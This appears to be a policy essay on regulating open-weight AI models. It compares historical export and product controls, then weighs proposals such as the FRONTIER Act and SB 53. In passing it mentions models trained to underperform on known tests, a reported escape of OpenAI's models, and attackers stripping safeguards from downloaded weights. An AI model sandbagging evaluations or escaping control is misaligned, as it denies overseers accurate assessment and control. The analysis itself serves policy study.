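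The encryption controls worked for years after substitutes existed. Anyone could have used the IDEA cipher in 1991, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that customers need time to fit new products into the systems they already have. A restriction on closed AI models might also have some effect after an open equivalent appears, because many people won't bother to switch. The NSA benefited from this because it wanted to read ordinary traffic in bulk. Slow switching would help less against biological attacks, because someone planning one has a strong reason to look for the substitute, and it takes only one such person to cause a disaster.

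The computer limits are an exception of the opposite kind, because the government loosened them before foreign rivals had caught up. The American companies that wanted to sell faster machines also supplied the forecasts that made the controls look hopeless. People who call today's AI rules futile have better evidence than the government had then, because CAISI and AISI test open models themselves. Even so, a claim that rivals will soon sell the same thing deserves more scrutiny when it comes from a company that would profit from weaker rules.

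Duties that produce data or a standard can also disappoint. Drug trials did little for generic makers until the law let them rely on those trials. The DNA protocol shows that a method can spread widely without being good enough. It has lasted and influenced government policy, but most consortium members still failed the test.

The need for American customers could also explain the whole pattern. Both restrictions on access applied to exports, so foreign rivals could ignore them and still sell to the same customers, whereas drug and car makers have to follow American rules to sell in the United States. Trials and standards may therefore have lasted because followers needed that market, not because trials and standards are a better kind of duty. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

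DNA screening has spread unevenly. Large companies that sell internationally often screen, while researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that the providers they use do little or none. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this more to missing rules and the cost of screening than to opposition to it. Market pressure and clear rules therefore seem to matter even when the method is freely available. The best evidence against this explanation is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which foreign companies adopted simply because it was public and useful.

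### Where the comparisons with AI fail

| Case | Do followers need the regulated market? | Can they legally use the leaders' findings? | Can anyone recall the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No | Yes, if published | No |
| Computers | No, but the main rival countries had similar controls | The controls produced few useful findings | Rarely, though inspectors could locate a machine |
| Drugs | Yes, to sell in the United States | Yes, the law lets them rely on the FDA's findings | Yes, for stock nobody has used |
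| Cars | Yes, to sell in California and the states that copied it | Yes, though they may have to license patents | Yes, for repairs |
| DNA | Partly, since the United States buys 30–40% | Yes, the protocol and some screening software are public | Hardly, though the seller knows the buyer |
| Open-weight AI | Partly, for hosted services but not for publishing weights | Yes, but only what the leaders publish | No |

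Encryption software is the closest match for open weights because nobody can recall copies of either, but the harms are very different. Strong encryption protects its users, and the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen has no comparable public benefit. The end of the encryption controls therefore shows that such limits are hard to maintain, but not that giving them up would be equally harmless for AI.

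American law may also treat the two differently. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled on free speech grounds for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without a licence. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A developer could make a similar argument for publishing weights, though it might be weaker because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code to learn from each other.

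The computer controls applied to large physical objects, so a government could find out where a machine had gone, even if it couldn't tell what the machine was doing. It can't do either with downloaded weights. Buyers also got around the limit by linking many small computers, each below it, into a cluster with computing power above it. This is a closer parallel, because developers can get around SB 53 in a similar way by training a capable model with little compute.

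The drug comparison fails mainly because an open-weight model that matches a closed one on benchmarks is still a different model. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so a fairly simple test can show that the original's trials apply to it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's safety tests can't be assumed to predict when GLM-5.2 will refuse. Findings about the danger of a capability apply to other models more readily than findings about the safety of a product.

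Drug law and SB 53 also treat test findings differently. A generic drug maker can rely on trial results even if it has never seen the full data. SB 53 gives open-weight developers no such right. Anyone can apply the methods in a published AI safety framework, but a developer can leave trade secrets out of what it publishes. SB 53 also doesn't compensate the leading developer for its testing. A drug company typically gets at least five years without generic copies, whereas a closed AI developer has a lead of perhaps four to eight months, with no guarantee.

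California can influence carmakers because a company that ignores its standards loses millions of customers, but DeepSeek can publish weights without having a single paying customer there. Pollution controls also stay on cars, since most owners have no reason to remove an exhaust filter and the state can test cars on the road. People who misuse a downloaded model want to remove its safeguards, and nobody can check whether they have.

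A DNA company ships a physical product to an address, so it has a chance to stop each order, whereas an open-weight developer has only one such chance, before release. Benchtop machines are a better comparison. Under the new American policy, a new machine will have to get clearance for each job from a screening system. This is possible because the manufacturer controls the hardware and software it sells, which an open-weight developer does not. Published weights most closely resemble the machines that laboratories bought before the policy, for which the policy offers only a voluntary exchange.

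## What rules would keep their value as open models catch up?

Rules for drugs and cars may have lasted because the companies that followed needed customers in the regulated market, but an AI developer can publish weights without any customers there. To keep its value, an AI rule has to bind open-weight developers in some other way, or produce something people can use even when it doesn't bind those developers. Five proposals for changing today's laws do this to different degrees.

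| Proposal | Does it reach open-weight developers? | What would last | Cost to open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tests for every sufficiently capable model | Yes on paper; in China only if Beijing takes part | Test results from before the weights are public | High if capable open models fail, none for weaker ones |
| Duties triggered by capability or company size | Yes, including those that train efficiently | A public measure of dangerous capability | Low if small developers are exempt |
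| Duties on hosts and deployers | It reaches their models on rented servers, but not private copies | Records of how people misuse open models | Low for companies that run models, high for download sites |
| More reporting and government testing | Testing does, with or without their consent | Findings about open and closed models | Very low |
| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | No, it creates competitors for them | Tested American weights | None; researchers gain models |

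### The same tests for open and closed models

In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic wants the test results to determine whether publishing a model's weights adds to the danger.

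The same test could be much harder for an open-weight model to pass. Suppose two models can each give 40 units of dangerous help without safeguards, on the scale used in the earlier example of three releases, and the law sets a limit of 12. The closed developer can meet the limit by blocking 70% of dangerous requests. The open-weight developer can't, because users can remove the safeguards, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous or keep the weights private. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights as a category, but it doesn't specify in its statement what should happen to a model that fails. If failing blocks a release, the proposal would in effect ban the most dangerous open models.

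Many technology companies had just taken a different position in an open letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI first abstained but later signed, and that Anthropic declined. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, so they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many of them have a commercial interest in this. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers for running open models.

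The Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to the argument about defenders. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the attack came from closed models with their refusals reduced, while the defenders had commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. That is a good reason to give verified defenders better access, as the firm recommends, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same model.

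The two sides are closer on testing than their dispute suggests. The letter's signatories favour rigorous evaluation and want public investment in shared tools for it. However, they also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and such protections would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

The strongest domestic objection is that a rich company can absorb testing costs more easily than a small open-source team can. If the tests cost $2 million per model, they would add 0.2% to a $1 billion training bill, but more than a third to the cost of training DeepSeek's V3, which the company reported as under $6 million. Mishcon de Reya thinks the right answer is to exempt less capable models, as long as AI companies don't set the threshold by themselves.

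It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

Anthropic acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. It thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Without that cooperation, an American testing rule would most burden American open-weight developers, which are already behind Moonshot. If the US government then blocked untested Chinese models, researchers would lose access to them too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House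 technology adviser, calls losing access to all Chinese models a "big problem for doing research" in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

### Duties triggered by capability or company size

A capability threshold would treat GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 alike despite their very different training compute, and it would also cover distilled models. Mishcon de Reya argues on legal grounds that such a threshold is easier to justify than a rule that singles out openness, because regulators usually care about capability, foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm.

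Developers would have to test every model to find out which ones the law requires them to test. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by requiring a short screening test for all large models and full tests only for those that score above a fixed level. The choice of screening test would matter a great deal, because GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models on one cyber test and far behind them on another. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test the developer had seen, but this would be harder if a government tester used its own private questions.

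The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, instead adds tests of company size. Its July text defines a large frontier developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Such a developer must publish a risk framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. A government-licensed independent verification organisation also assesses developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A supporter quoted by the office of Rep. Obernolte, who introduced the bill, argues that tying the rules to research spending lets smaller companies concentrate on building technology.

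These size tests would include some companies that California's revenue test leaves out. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 alone, so it would meet FRONTIER's lower revenue test, though it might not have spent $1 billion. But the bill also keeps California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't cover a company that trains its models with less compute than that, however much the company earns.

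FRONTIER would also make the compute problem permanent. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that officials could adjust the thresholds to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the July text, which directs them to consider efficiency gains, only lets them raise the thresholds. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.5 × 10^25 in two years, when the first review of the thresholds would be due. Officials would then need to lower the compute threshold by almost two-thirds to keep covering the same capability, which the July text would not allow.

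Company size works better as an exemption than as a trigger. Exempting small teams spares them the cost of compliance, but a small team can still build a dangerous model, especially by distilling someone else's. Combining a low size limit for the exemption with a capability trigger would leave fewer such gaps than combining either one with a compute threshold.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

Lawmakers could also regulate the companies that run open models for customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as companies able to run Chinese weights this way. A law could require such companies to check a model's test results before offering it, run filters, and report serious misuse. MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail government tests would work largely through them, and CEPS wants similar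 duties for download sites.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that never became law, would have counted publishing an open-source frontier model as deploying it. It would also have created an AI Safety Review Office and put companies that rent out computing infrastructure under federal oversight.

Duties on hosts cover a model wherever its developer is based, which no duty on developers can do. Hosts could also report misuse that the developer can't see, which would help show whether open models cause more harm than closed ones.

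The most serious objection is that the people who most need watching can run the model on their own machines. Another problem, the Manhattan Institute notes, is that competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing, which leaves little money for safety checks. A host that skips these checks can charge less, as DNA companies that don't screen orders already do.

The effect on research depends on which hosts the law covers. Duties on companies that run models would still let researchers download weights and study them privately, while duties on download sites would affect almost every researcher who uses open models. Mishcon de Reya also describes lawful work that depends on local copies, such as analysing privileged documents that can't leave a firm's systems, or testing a client's security with written permission when safeguards on commercial models block the task. If hosts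 had to monitor use, more of this work would move to private machines.

### More reporting and government testing

Governments could rely less on restricting what closed models do for customers and put more effort into testing what all models can do. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models without needing legal power over Moonshot or Z.ai. The findings remain useful after closed developers lose their lead, and the testing doesn't hinder open research. The signatories of the open letter would presumably support much of this, since they asked for public spending on evaluation.

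Several bills would expand this work. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would require the Department of Energy to start standardised tests, some of them classified, of advanced models within 90 days. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would miss many of the open models most worth testing. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This tracking could warn governments earlier than tests of finished models would.

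Broader definitions of a safety incident would help too. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury. A rule like FRONTIER's would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's models, which SB 53 did not cover.

Axios reports that a Massachusetts bill Anthropic endorsed in 2026 required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and that OpenAI later backed a weaker version. The fixed schedule is a weakness because a capability that appears just after one test might go unreported for almost six months, and by then an open model could have it. Tests tied to each major release would give a more reliable warning.

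Government testers also need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. It suggests that with about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral would double the number of companies, so testing open models properly would need a much bigger budget.

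The main objection to relying on testing and reporting is that they don't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and they asked for such standards and mandatory independent audits. But when open-weight developers are outside American jurisdiction, the only practical alternative to testing their models is often to do nothing.

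### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would rather give American developers a reason to publish the weights of good models. Leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and model theft, but competitors who coordinate their conduct risk breaking antitrust law. The institute's proposal, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would give them legal protection for such cooperation. In return, a laboratory that used the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

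Gupta and colleagues think developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. Regular American releases would impose no duty on DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they might draw users away from them. Researchers would have more models to study, and each release would come with an independent evaluation that other developers could learn from.

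It is hard to choose how good the released models should be. An American model that trails the leading Chinese models by as much as Amazon's Ergo does is unlikely to win many users from them. A model that overtakes them would also give attackers a better open model and shorten the lag between closed and open models that other safeguards rely on. The evaluations would have to allow strong general ability but limit dangerous abilities. Filtering training data may make this possible in biology, but it is much harder in cybersecurity.

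Developers normally want their models to pass safety evaluations, but under this trade, a developer that fears distillation may prefer to fail and keep its weights private. Independent evaluators can't fully prevent this, because the developer decides how much effort to put into making the model safe to publish.

Congress might also grant its side of the bargain without getting anything in return. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their responses. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) mentions safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. If the companies get this permission without releasing any weights, they will have less reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's terms.

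### How current federal measures treat open weights

The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models, an omission MacCarthy wants to correct. Review before release is most useful against misuse for these models, because their developers can't fix them afterwards.

The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) apply to companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. At least four of the six have published open weights, so auditors could examine how they decide what to publish. The six don't include Amazon, which made the best American open-weight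 model, or any Chinese developer.

Three bills would go further, though none had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would survive all three. That is a big change since June, when a plan from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

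The July text of FRONTIER deals with open weights most directly. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sold access to a model and then published its weights couldn't simply reuse the original assessment, which may have relied on server-side filters. The rule is useful for staged releases, though the compute threshold limits whom it covers.

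FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk has a weakness that matters more as open models improve. It covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", so a closed developer could argue that its model's help no longer counts once an open-weight model gives the same help to anyone. A separate exclusion, for information that people can find elsewhere, covers only sources "other than a foundation model", and a court might apply that limit to both provisions. Adding the same words to the "publicly available" clause would remove the doubt.

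Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. With open weights, a regulator can prevent copying only before release. But an American licence requirement can't stop Z.ai from publishing in China, so the rule might mainly delay American open models unless it also applied to hosts.

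The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention open weights. The liability rule could be especially expensive for open-weight developers if it covered copies modified by others, which the developer can't monitor or repair. Limiting liability to faults present at release would keep the incentive to test without making developers responsible for every later change.

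SAFE's evaluators would produce better evidence than company reports do, but they can't work inside a Chinese laboratory that refuses them. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after becoming law, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. If open models lag by four to eight months, by the time most of the bill took effect they would match closed models released 10 to 14 months after it became law. The evaluators would have had no chance to examine those closed models before open ones caught up.
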